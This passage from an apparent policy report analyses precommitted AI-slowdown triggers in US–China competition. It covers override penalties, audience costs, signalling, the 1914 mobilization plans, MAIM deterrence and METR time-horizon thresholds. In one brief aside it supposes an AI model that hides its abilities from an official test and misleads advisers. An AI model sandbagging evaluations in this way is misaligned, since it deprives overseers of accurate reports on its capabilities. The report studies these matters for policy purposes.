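Letting the leader override the trigger at a set penalty can work better than a fixed trigger. Suppose that once the trigger has fired, the leader knows whether the danger is real. By switching, the leader loses 40 in support and ambition. If the leader ignores a real danger, the country loses 100, but only 30 of that falls on the leader, perhaps because the rest will come after the next election. If the switch is needless, the country loses 20, and all of it falls on the leader.

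If overriding the trigger carried no penalty, this leader would ignore a real danger, because the leader loses 30 by ignoring it and 40 by switching. A penalty above 10 raises the loss from ignoring the danger above 40, so the leader switches. In a false alarm, the leader would lose 40 + 20 = 60 by switching, so the leader overrides the trigger as long as the penalty is below 60. Any penalty between 10 and 60 therefore leads to the right decision in both cases. The only remaining losses come from dangers the trigger missed, and the expected loss is 4.0.

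| Arrangement | Loss from missed dangers | Loss from needless switches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Free judgement, nothing talked away | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Free judgement, half the switches talked away | 10.5 | 0.4 | 10.9 |
| Trigger with a well-priced override | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The trigger with an override beats free judgement once leaders would talk themselves out of more than about 12 percent of switches, compared with 21 percent for the fixed trigger. But honest free judgement still beats every other arrangement in the table, so the case for binding depends almost entirely on q. Someone who thinks leaders usually act on good evidence should not want this trigger, with or without an override.

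The result also depends on how likely and how harmful the danger is. If its probability is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the fixed trigger does better only when leaders talk themselves out of at least about 45 percent of switches, because most of its alarms are now false. The trigger's accuracy matters about as much. If it caught 60 percent of dangers with 20 percent false alarms, that share, q, would have to be above 52 percent.

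The comparison so far assumes that the fixed trigger is perfectly binding, which no real trigger is. If leaders explained away one in ten of the times it fired, its loss would rise to about 7.0, and it would beat free judgement only if leaders using free judgement talked themselves out of more than roughly 29 percent of switches. A commitment that leaders can ignore as easily as their own advisers has no advantage here.

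The calculation for the override assumes that the leader knows the truth. If the leader instead judges correctly 95 percent of the time after the trigger fires, whether the alarm is true or false, the expected loss rises from 4.0 to about 4.9. That is still less than the fixed trigger's 5.6, but the range of workable penalties for overriding shrinks to between 11 and 55. The loss would be higher if the leader's errors had the same cause as the trigger's. For example, a model that hid its abilities from the official test might also mislead the president's advisers.

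Drafters would also have to guess the leader's switching cost. The override works when that cost is 40, but a president who thinks America is a month from winning the race might put it at 120, and the price of overriding would then have to be above 90. Even a price of 90 would make a president with a switching cost of 40 obey every false alarm. In this example, no single price works for all leaders if their switching costs differ by more than 50.

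The figure of 4.0 assumes that the penalty for overriding falls only on the leader, as with embarrassment, and that the country loses nothing. If the country loses the same amount as the leader, as it could if the override damaged its alliances, then a penalty of 20 adds back 1.6, which is exactly what the override had saved. A trigger with an override would then be no better than the fixed trigger. This is a practical reason to keep the penalty low, even though a higher one might look more serious.

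Finally, the example leaves out how companies might respond to knowing about the trigger, which is the kind of effect that interested Kydland and Prescott. If companies became more careful and this halved the probability of danger to 0.1, the fixed trigger's loss would fall to 3.8. The trigger would then beat free judgement once leaders talked themselves out of about 11 percent of switches. But companies might also learn to keep their test scores just under the threshold, which would make the trigger worse.

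### What a government gains by waiting

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. It is largest when the decision is hard to reverse and good information is coming. Suppose the government in the same example has no trigger and will learn the truth if it waits a year. The expected loss is 16 from switching now, which is needless 80 percent of the time, and 20 from never switching. If a real danger would do 30 of damage during the year, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.2 × 30 = 6. Waiting is better as long as that damage is below 80.

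People who expect AI to improve very quickly will think the damage could be near 100, since a dangerous system might be beyond anyone's control within the year, while those who expect slow progress will think it is small. This disagreement affects the value of waiting more than any general view about rules does.

A government that says "we'll slow down if testers find this ability" is also waiting for information. But it gives up the freedom to decide later what that information means, so a defender of free judgement has to argue that the meaning will be hard to predict.

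Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that confident AI policies rest on hidden assumptions about the future. They organize those assumptions into three questions, which ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or planning to imitate. The answers combine into eight possible worlds.

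AI that could do AI research by itself would be strong evidence that we are in one of the four worlds with superintelligence, but the right response to the slowdown offer from the opening case would still depend on whether copying is easy and whether China is racing. If China is racing and copying is hard, Sullivan and Feldman think mutual restraint is plausible but fragile. If China is racing and copying is easy, they think shared fear could make a deal more viable, though still difficult to enforce. If China isn't racing and copying is hard, the United States could comfortably slow down alone, without any offer. If China isn't racing and copying is easy, they find the case for holding back somewhat stronger, but worry that China might race in secret.

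A longer rule with a branch for each of these worlds would help, but nobody can write a precise branch today for a question that people will only start asking in 2029. Sullivan and Feldman expect some of the questions to change. If superintelligence came within reach, they would add one about whether it was beneficial or dangerous.

They want officials to choose the world that seems most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the worst worlds. The government would have a plan ready for each world, and intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one to another. Officials would also know which policies they could reverse if the forecast changed. This is discretionary reassessment with signposts and a lot of preparation. Its weakness is that it relies on senior officials to recommend a change "when it begins to look as though a different world is most likely",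 and those who built their careers on the old forecast may be slow to see it.

Two RAND papers take a similar approach. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or slow it down. The strategy aims to avoid disaster for the country whichever course AI takes, and to maximize the long-term options of whoever is in charge. *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) assumes that keeping open the possibility of working with China later serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort for doing so.

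This advice is attractive partly because it requires little agreement. Hawks and doves can both support better defences and a working contact in Beijing. But an option has value only if the government would eventually use it. If leaders always find a reason to wait another year, keeping options open has the same result as deciding never to switch.

Recent history also gives some support to judging at the time. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, list events that overturned presidents' plans. George W. Bush wanted to reduce America's global commitments before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions swept the Arab world. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine. A rule written in the first month of any of these presidencies would probably not have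 covered the event that followed.

Chorev and Predd think that policymakers could foresee many of the underlying trends but hadn't planned for the hardest versions of them, and so had to scramble. This is a reason not to rely on a fixed list of triggers, and about as strong a reason not to assume that a government will think well in a crisis it hasn't prepared for.

### Automatic escalation and the plans of 1914

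The most serious objection to automatic responses is that they can start a war nobody wanted. The usual example is the summer of 1914, though historians still disagree about whether it is a good one.

In 1914, the great powers of Europe had detailed mobilization plans built around railway timetables. After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia's generals argued against mobilizing only on the Austrian front, because a partial mobilization would disrupt a full one if they needed it later. Tsar Nicholas II approved a full mobilization on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and approved it again the next day. Germany's plan was even more dangerous, because it called for a rapid attack on France through Belgium, and so mobilizing meant almost immediate war.

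A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known case against the plans in his book *War by Timetable* (1969). He argued that the timetables drew the powers into a general war that their statesmen had not set out to fight. On 1 August, for example, Wilhelm heard that Britain might keep France out of the war and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke said it couldn't be done. The general staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment the year before. (The report from London turned out to be a misunderstanding. A German railway general, Hermann von Staabs, later claimed that the trains could have been turned around.)

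Marc Trachtenberg rejected this account in his 1990 article *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*. He argued that the leaders knew mobilization was likely to mean war, chose it anyway, and did not lose control to their generals. Historians who think Germany's leaders wanted a war, or at least accepted one, also tend to give the timetables a smaller role.

Trachtenberg seems right that the mobilization plans weren't fully automatic. The tsar had to give the order, and he withdrew it for a night. So 1914 is a rather poor example of a precommitted trigger, because the plans fixed what mobilization would involve but left the decision to start it with the rulers. It is a better example of what happens when a government prepares only one response. Wilhelm had the authority to choose another plan, but Moltke had no current one to give him. That supports Sullivan and Feldman's idea of keeping a plan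 ready for each world.

A chain reaction is still a danger if two countries have triggers that can set each other off. Suppose the United States starts a crash programme when it thinks China is close to superintelligence, and China has the same rule about the United States. If each trigger has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19 percent, and either could start both programmes. A trigger that threatens an attack would be far worse. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

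Slowing down by mistake does harm too, but it gives the other side little reason to attack. So it seems sensible to automate triggers for restraint more than triggers for acceleration or force. People who mainly fear being overtaken by China will again want the reverse.

### If racing becomes more dangerous

All of this assumes that a government knows what it wants in each situation, but its interests may change as the race goes on. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other.

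Root then adds features of the real contest. Competition gets worse when he includes the powerful new weapons that might follow from a breakthrough, or the chance of a pre-emptive strike. It also gets worse when the game is repeated, which is a bit surprising because repetition is the textbook way for selfish players to learn to cooperate. Existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing the wrong goals) and the spread of dangerous systems, have the opposite effect and could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

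A simple calculation, again with hypothetical numbers that aren't Root's, shows how this could happen. Suppose each country gains 5 a year by racing, whatever the other does, and would lose 100 in a disaster. If its own racing adds 2 percentage points a year to the risk of disaster, its expected loss is 2 a year and it keeps racing. If the added risk rises to 6 points, the expected loss is 6, and the country would rather stop even if its rival carries on. The choice depends on the risk a country adds by its own racing, so if nearly all the danger comes from its rival, it gains little safety by stopping alone, however high the total risk is.

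A trigger would serve a very different purpose depending on whether racing still benefits a country. While it does, a promise to slow down goes against the country's interest when it has to act, so the promise needs strong enforcement. Once the risk has grown enough, each government may want to slow down anyway, and the trigger mostly helps them notice the change and act on it before the next system arrives. But no government can observe the added risk directly, and each has reasons to underestimate it.

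Even a clear estimate of the risk might not be enough to stop a race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms and find that when the market is larger than a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Commitment devices can improve outcomes in some environments but not all. States differ from firms in many ways, but they could also keep racing when each government understands that the race is a bad bet, because each expects the other to continue.

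## Would a rival believe the commitment, and should it be told?

A rival will believe a commitment if it thinks the government would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Leaders can try to make breaking it embarrassing by committing in public. The evidence suggests that the embarrassment is real but fairly small, and that a leader can reduce it by pointing to new information. With AI, there will almost always be some. Telling the rival about a promise of restraint still seems better than keeping quiet, but the case for announcing a threat of force is much weaker.

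### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two ways a leader can convince another state that a commitment is serious. Leaders can tie their hands, by creating a cost they will bear only if they don't follow through, or sink costs, by taking on a cost at the start that they bear whatever they do later. The cost of breaking a public commitment is called an audience cost, because the voters, colleagues or foreign governments who heard the promise impose it.

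Suppose the president tells China that the United States will halt its largest training runs if China does the same. He could tie his hands by announcing the offer on television and asking voters to hold him to it. Or he could sink costs by spending $5 billion on an inspection agency. The money is gone whether or not he keeps the promise, so it isn't a penalty for breaking it. It persuades China only because a president with no interest in a slowdown would be less likely to spend it.

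In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. If a signal that required little sacrifice could convince the rival, leaders who didn't intend to follow through would send it too, and the rival would stop believing it. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, partly because a pledge carries no penalty if they keep it. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made retreat more damaging is less likely to retreat.

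Real leaders sometimes bluff, which Fearon recognized as a puzzle for his model. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offered a partial explanation. Mobilizing an army sinks costs, because the state has to pay for it, and ties hands, because it improves the state's chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible in a model with both effects. The inspection agency also has both, because it costs money and makes a slowdown easier to carry out.

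Audience costs could supply the penalty in the previous section's override example, where any penalty between 10 and 60 led to the right decision. A public pledge that creates a penalty of 15 would be enough, provided the audience punishes a leader who breaks it.

### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

Michael Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), using survey experiments on American adults. In the main experiment, everyone read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he threatened to push the invaders back but didn't send troops. The outcome was the same in both versions, so any difference in approval had to come from the broken threat. About 49 percent disapproved of the president who didn't carry out his threat, compared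 with 33 percent for the president who said the country would stay out.

A loss of 16 points would worry most presidents, but it may overstate the penalty for breaking a promise. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated disapproval of the inconsistency from disapproval of having made the threat, and found that the second accounted for a good part of the total. Tomz's respondents were also judging the president who had made the threat. In this report's opening case, a different president made the slowdown offer, and voters might not blame the one who must carry it out much for dropping it.

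It is also less certain that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. But they also cite a 2025 survey experiment by Makito Takei that concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. A president may therefore face some penalty for abandoning a slowdown, but nobody has shown that it would be nearly as large as the benefit he might see in winning the race.

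Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found a more serious problem for precommitted triggers in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). They ran a similar experiment but varied the president's party, the reaction of other politicians, and whether the president cited new information as the reason for backing down. The president's party made little difference, but citing new information substantially reduced the public's disapproval.

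In many ways this is how voters ought to behave. A president who threatened war because of a false report shouldn't have to start one when he learns the truth. Forgiveness works like an escape clause, and the previous section showed why a commitment may need one. But voters can't easily tell whether the new information justifies backing down or whether the president was looking for an excuse.

An AI trigger is unusually easy to explain away like this because the event that sets it off consists largely of new information. In the opening case, the president could truthfully cite the few failed tests, the laboratory's analysis of them, the latest estimate of China's progress, and whatever the system did the following week as new information. If citing them halved the penalty from 15 to 7.5, the leader in the override example would ignore a real danger.

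The historical record gives further reason for doubt. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied crises since the Second World War in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and found little evidence that audience costs had worked as the theory predicts. Leaders usually avoided threats that clearly committed them. Domestic audiences cared more about whether the policy was good than whether the leader had been consistent, and their concern for national honour didn't depend much on whether the leader had made an explicit threat. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs* (2012) and was similarly sceptical.

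These findings are consistent with Tomz's experiment, which suggests that voters dislike broken threats. Leaders may avoid situations in which they would have to break one. If they mostly make clear threats that they expect to carry out, historians will find few broken ones. But the findings mean that a government can't count on a public statement alone to create a large penalty for backing down.

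Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, goes further and argues that states almost never tie their hands over war. They prefer to keep the freedom to stay out of what he calls the wrong war, even if this makes their commitments less credible. Every alliance treaty since 1945 includes language that lets a member decide not to fight without violating the treaty. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine, didn't give computers the power to start a nuclear war. When states want to be more convincing, they are more likely to sink costs.

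If Reiter is right, we should expect any published American or Chinese threat over AI to have a good deal of room in its wording. He limits the argument to commitments to go to war, however, because the consequences of inflexibility are so severe there. A government might be more willing to bind itself to a licensing rule or a slowdown, where a mistake would be expensive but not usually catastrophic. (Someone who thinks that losing the AI race would be catastrophic will disagree.)

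### Does this work in China?

Researchers first used audience costs to explain why democracies might make more believable threats than dictatorships, since voters can remove a leader who backs down. But Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that an authoritarian leader can also face these costs if powerful people at home can coordinate to punish him, have reason to do so, and are visible enough for foreigners to take them into account. These people could be senior party officials or generals.

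Weeks compared how often other states resisted threats from different kinds of government in disputes since the Second World War. Democracies had no clear advantage over most types of autocracy. Other states more often resisted threats from personalist dictatorships, in which the leader controls the careers of anyone who could remove him.

By this account, China's one-party system should be able to make fairly credible commitments. But Xi Jinping has concentrated a lot of power in himself since Weeks wrote. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022, which makes it harder to imagine senior officials punishing him for abandoning a promise about AI. China may therefore have moved closer to the type of government whose threats Weeks found less convincing. Even if senior officials could punish him, Washington might not know it, because foreigners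 see very little of what happens among the party's leaders.

Nationalist protesters are another possible audience. Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that the Chinese government signals resolve by allowing anti-foreign protests, which are risky to stop, and flexibility by preventing them. It allowed protests after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but held them back in 2001 after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Allowing protests may help Beijing make a threat over Taiwan credible, but protesters seem unlikely to demand that the government honour a limit on training runs, and might even welcome a decision to abandon one.

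How Beijing would read an American commitment also matters. Snyder and Borghard argued that authoritarian governments often don't understand democracies' threats the way the theory assumes. Chinese officials may doubt that American voters would punish a president much for breaking a promise to China, and they may well be right. Patell and Guest point out that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. So if an American company kept training a model during a slowdown, Beijing might conclude that Washington had broken its word, even if the White House had tried to stop the company.

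### When the prize is very large

Patell and Guest consider the hardest promise for the country leading in AI to make. China might attack the United States to stop it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. The United States would like to promise that it won't use this advantage to threaten China's survival, which they call trampling, but why would China believe it?

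A penalty that looks large today may look small to a country that has become vastly more powerful. If AI makes the country's economy grow enormously, the money it would lose by breaking its word will seem trivial. Other states usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but a dominant country might not need their cooperation.

The type-shift problem is that the government's aims may change, because an election can bring in new people or the same officials may want different things once they have more power. Even if China correctly judges that today's president would never attack, it has to worry about who will be in charge when the advantage arrives.

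Their formal model of tying hands has three stages. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first makes a pledge, with a penalty *m* for breaking it. China then decides whether to attack. If it attacks, each side loses *c*. Otherwise, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive United States values dominance at *V*<sub>D</sub>, and a restrained one values it at zero. China would lose *V*<sub>B</sub> if dominated, which is worse for it than war.

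Suppose, for illustration, that dominance is worth 60 to an aggressive United States, that each side would lose 20 in a war, and that China would lose 100 if it were dominated. The pledge works if the penalty for breaking it is at least 60, because even an aggressive United States would then keep its word and China would have no reason to attack. In general, the penalty *m* must be at least as large as the value of dominance, *V*<sub>D</sub>. Both kinds of government make the pledge, so China cannot learn from it which kind it faces. China is safe only because the penalty is big enough to restrain either kind. It is hard to see where such a penalty would come from, since losing a few points in the polls would not be enough.

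The pledge reveals which kind of government China faces only if an aggressive one would rather go to war now than make a promise it would have to keep. In the example, this requires a penalty of at least 80, which is the value of dominance plus the losses from war. The aggressive government must also lose at least 20 by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that China will catch up. Both conditions could hold, but a government wouldn't want to rely heavily on them.

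Sinking costs works even less well here. A restrained United States would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 80 because it also expects to gain dominance afterwards. The aggressive government will therefore pay any amount the restrained one would. In the usual model of threats, spending money is persuasive because the state that cares most about the issue gains the most from being believed, but with promises of restraint, the state that gains the most is the one its rival should fear.

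Patell and Guest think a signal is more promising if the state pays upfront and recovers the payment by keeping its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. They admit that this is far outside normal policy, and that a payment small enough for politicians to accept might be too small to restrain a dominant country.

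They model the type-shift problem by supposing that a restrained government turns aggressive with probability *p* before the advantage arrives. China then expects to lose *p* × *V*<sub>B</sub> by waiting, so it holds back only if *p* is no more than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, or 20 percent in the example. Because the United States elects a president every four years, China could easily think *p* is higher than that.

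This calculation assumes that the newly aggressive government would break the pledge, but it wouldn't if the penalty still exceeded the value it places on dominance. So a change of government is most dangerous when the penalty was barely large enough to deter the old government, or when the penalty falls on the person who made the promise and disappears when that person leaves office. Ordinary audience costs are probably the second kind.

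A rival is easier to reassure when it is uncertain. Patell and Guest note that China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it for trampling. Suppose China puts these probabilities at 50, 60 and 80 percent. The chance that all three are true is then 24 percent, above the 20 percent at which it would attack. If American assurances lowered the last figure from 80 to 60 percent, the combined chance would fall to 18 percent and China would hold back, even though it still thought the United States would probably abuse the advantage if it gained one. The assurances also need to last only until China catches up or finds some other protection.

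Regular diplomacy can help keep the promise credible when governments change, because each new administration can repeat it. But China will also look at what the United States does. New chip restrictions, for example, could undo much of the reassurance.

### How big is the prize?

Fearon himself doubts that AI would make one country so dominant. In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. A country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is very dangerous to invade, however advanced the attacker's other weapons are. North Korea has a tiny economy, but nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by the United States.

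To escape this, a country with AGI would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces at once or build an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks either would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation that nobody could test. Meanwhile, the rival could hide its weapons, add decoys, or find another way to deliver them. Better AI could still reduce the damage an attacker expects, which might set off a dangerous arms race. He also grants that early users of AI on the battlefield may be able to seize territory that is less important.

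The chapter bears fairly directly on audience costs, though it isn't about them. If AI can't give the United States control over a nuclear-armed China, dominance is worth less to an aggressive president, and a smaller penalty will be enough to make him keep his promise. China also has less to fear. If its loss in the example were 50 instead of 100, it would hold back as long as the chance of a change for the worse was below 40 percent. A promise to slow down also becomes more believable, because neither side expects to gain as much by cheating.

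These calculations, however, depend on what each government believes. Karl Mueller, in another chapter in Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders could attack because they expect AI to give their rival a decisive advantage, even if they are wrong. Fearon's argument would make American promises more credible only if people in Beijing accepted it too, and it is harder for them to accept when the White House talks about winning the race as if everything depended on it.

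### Announcing it, telling only the rival, or keeping it secret

If a government announces its trigger, companies can plan their data centres around it, and the rival knows which actions will bring which response. Voters, Congress and allies can complain if the government ignores it. Deterrence requires some form of communication. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but it fails as a deterrent because the Soviet leader hasn't yet announced it.

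An announcement also gives rivals information. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon rewrote its rules on autonomous weapons to reassure rivals, those rivals might infer that it knew about a new capability and speed up their own work. A published threshold could have the same effect. If Washington announced that it would act when an AI system could do a certain kind of research, Beijing would reasonably ask how close American laboratories were to building one.

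Scott Sagan's *The Commitment Trap* (2000) describes a more dangerous effect. It considers whether the United States should threaten nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attacks. Such a threat may deter an attack. But if one happens anyway, the president will feel pressure to use nuclear weapons to protect America's reputation for keeping its word, even if he would never otherwise have done so.

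Sagan's main example was the Gulf War. In January 1991 George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that the American people would demand "the strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Bush had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons. Iraq set fire to the oil fields anyway. It didn't use its chemical weapons against the coalition, and some people credit the veiled threat for that. If Iraq had used them, Bush would have had to choose between a nuclear attack he didn't want and showing that the threat was empty.

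A threat can deter a rival and still be a mistake. Suppose that without a threat, the rival crosses a line 20 percent of the time and the government attacks in 5 percent of those cases, so the chance of an attack is 1 percent. With a threat, the rival crosses only 10 percent of the time, but the government attacks in half of those cases, so the chance of an attack rises to 5 percent. If an attack does nothing to undo the crossing, the threat is worth making only when a crossing is more than 40 percent as bad as an attack. These figures are invented, but the same problem would arise with any threat a government hopes never to carry out.

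Governments use strategic ambiguity to get some of the deterrent effect of a threat without being trapped into carrying it out. The United States has long left it unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan, to discourage China from attacking without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence. A government can be vague about the threshold, the response, or both. Bush's letter was clear about what Iraq must not do but vague about what would follow. By Sagan's argument, being vague about the response doesn't remove the pressure to act, because people will still expect the government to do something terrible.

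Promises need to be clearer than threats. A rival may be deterred by the possibility of harm, but it is unlikely to slow its own AI programme in return for an unspecified benefit. It will want to know what the United States would stop, for how long, and how anyone could check. So if a trigger combines an offer with a threat, it might be sensible to spell out the offer and say less about the threat.

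Telling only the rival avoids some of the pressure, because neither leader has to worry about looking weak in public. In the best-known example, during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months, and warned that the promise would lapse if Moscow revealed it. The missiles were gone by April 1963. Most American voters didn't know about the promise, but the Kennedy administration kept it, presumably in part because Moscow would have noticed if the missiles had stayed.

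Private messages can be more informative than most accounts of signalling would predict. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) discusses a case in which Germany privately told Russia its position in noncommittal terms. The message was informative even though German leaders hadn't risked their reputation at home or made any explicit sacrifice. One explanation is that even a quiet warning can damage a relationship and lead the other side to look for new allies, so a government won't send one without a reason. This explanation fits warnings better than reassurances, since every government would like its rival to relax.

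A private promise also might not outlast the president who made it. In the Cuban case, Kennedy had to keep his promise within months, while he was still in office, but an AI trigger might go unused for years. A new president could then say that the promise was never official, and China would have no public statement to cite. The US–China dialogue on AI could reduce this risk if each new administration confirmed the trigger there, though so far the two governments have used the dialogue only to exchange views.

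A trigger kept secret within the government can't deter or reassure anyone abroad. It can still prompt planners to think again, as a signpost does, and secrecy prevents a rival from deliberately stopping just short of the line. But a secret trigger is the easiest kind to explain away, because the officials who want to ignore it may be the only people who know it exists.

Congress could provide a partial remedy. Weeks's work suggests that an audience doesn't have to be the whole public, as long as it can punish the leader. If the administration gave its secret triggers to the congressional intelligence committees, a few legislators would know when it had ignored one. They couldn't discuss it openly, but they could demand an explanation and contest its budget requests. This would work only if the administration told them the truth. Patell and Guest note that covert action law already has exceptions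 that can keep most members of those committees uninformed indefinitely.

For a trigger that adds restraint, then, it seems best to announce the threshold and the offer, and to discuss the details privately with the rival. Commitment traps are less of a worry here, because being pushed into an unnecessary pause is usually much less harmful than being pushed into a war. People who think a few months' delay could lose the race will see less difference between the two harms, and may want to keep even the offer secret until they know whether China would accept it.

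### The dispute over mutual assured AI malfunction

Threats against a rival's AI projects raise all of these problems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Because each state expects this, none should try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

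Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the leading AI powers already deterred one another, whether or not anyone had announced a threat. They also wanted to make this deterrence more stable by having states clarify how a confrontation would escalate and distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services. These claims are in tension, because a deterrent that exists by default doesn't need a stated red line, but one that is stable only when each side knows what the other will tolerate does.

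A stated line seems necessary for at least some purposes. MAIM is about the development of a capability, which happens gradually in buildings also used for harmless work, whereas nuclear deterrence is mostly about the use of a weapon, which is hard to miss. A laboratory might cross its rival's unstated line without knowing it existed. Schelling's idea of attaching small penalties to small steps seems to fit this case too.

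Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues, published by RAND, is about how a state could deter attacks on its own AI projects. He says explicit red lines can make a threat of retaliation more credible, but they can also let an opponent safely go right up to the line, when a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. Leaders dislike rigid commitments, and he finds many examples from the past decade of American and Russian leaders not following through on them. Some threats don't need a public commitment, because retaliating would be in the victim's interest anyway.

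Mueller also expects the threat to be weakest against small attacks. China would presumably believe that the United States might respond very forcefully to a large attack on its infrastructure. The threat is less believable for a limited or ambiguous attack, where the victim may not even know who was responsible. Retaliation in kind would also not necessarily deter a state that was losing the race, which Mueller compares to a chess player who is happy to give up a rook for the opponent's queen.

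The two kinds of red line could also be incompatible. Suppose China announces that it will disable any American project that reaches a certain capability, and the United States announces that it will retaliate for any attack on its laboratories. Each threat might be sensible alone, and each government might have bound itself to carry out its threat to make it credible. If an American laboratory then reaches the capability, both governments have to back down or start a conflict. Schelling warned about two sides binding themselves to positions that can't both be met, though the result here could be much worse than a lost sale.

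Patell and Guest question whether states have to rely on threats. In a later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. They claim only that reassurance deserves a comparison with the alternatives, not that it is the best policy, and their own model shows how hard it would be in the worst case. But keeping a doubtful China from attacking would take less reassurance than convincing it that the United States was harmless.

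Analysts also disagree about how likely anyone is to attack. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of a wide range of estimates, and a RAND group that includes Mueller at the low end. Mueller points out that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it, in which case damaging American laboratories would be self-defeating. Fearon thinks the military advantage from AGI is too uncertain to justify pre-emptive attacks. If Mueller and Fearon are right, announcing a threat to attack would mostly create a commitment trap where there had been little danger.

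The case for stating a line is stronger if one thinks that China or the United States would attack even without having stated one. A warning would then at least prevent an attack caused by a misunderstanding. That government could deliver the warning privately and describe the kind of project that would alarm it, without promising a particular response. Making the response automatic would be much riskier, since evidence about a secret AI project is likely to be incomplete and a false alarm could lead to nuclear war.

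A red line of this kind could also undermine triggers for restraint. In the opening case, the United States offers a slowdown once an AI system can do AI research without human direction. A rival might treat that same capability as a bid for dominance. If China had threatened to attack any project that reached it, American officials would have a strong reason not to certify that a system had passed the test. They would be slower to make the offer, and Beijing would be less likely to learn from Washington that a system had passed.

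## How do AI thresholds come to be wrong?

A threshold can be wrong when a government adopts it, or become wrong later. Testers may be unable to tell whether a system has crossed it, or AI may reach it before anyone has prepared. What the government measures may stop tracking the danger, and a rival who knows the threshold may stop just short of it. Most repairs bring back some of the judgement that governments adopt triggers to avoid.

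### One system on both sides of a line

Time horizons are an obvious candidate for an AI threshold because they express ability in units that are easy to understand. METR introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that can be written like this:

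P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. An agent may finish in a few minutes a task that takes a person two hours.

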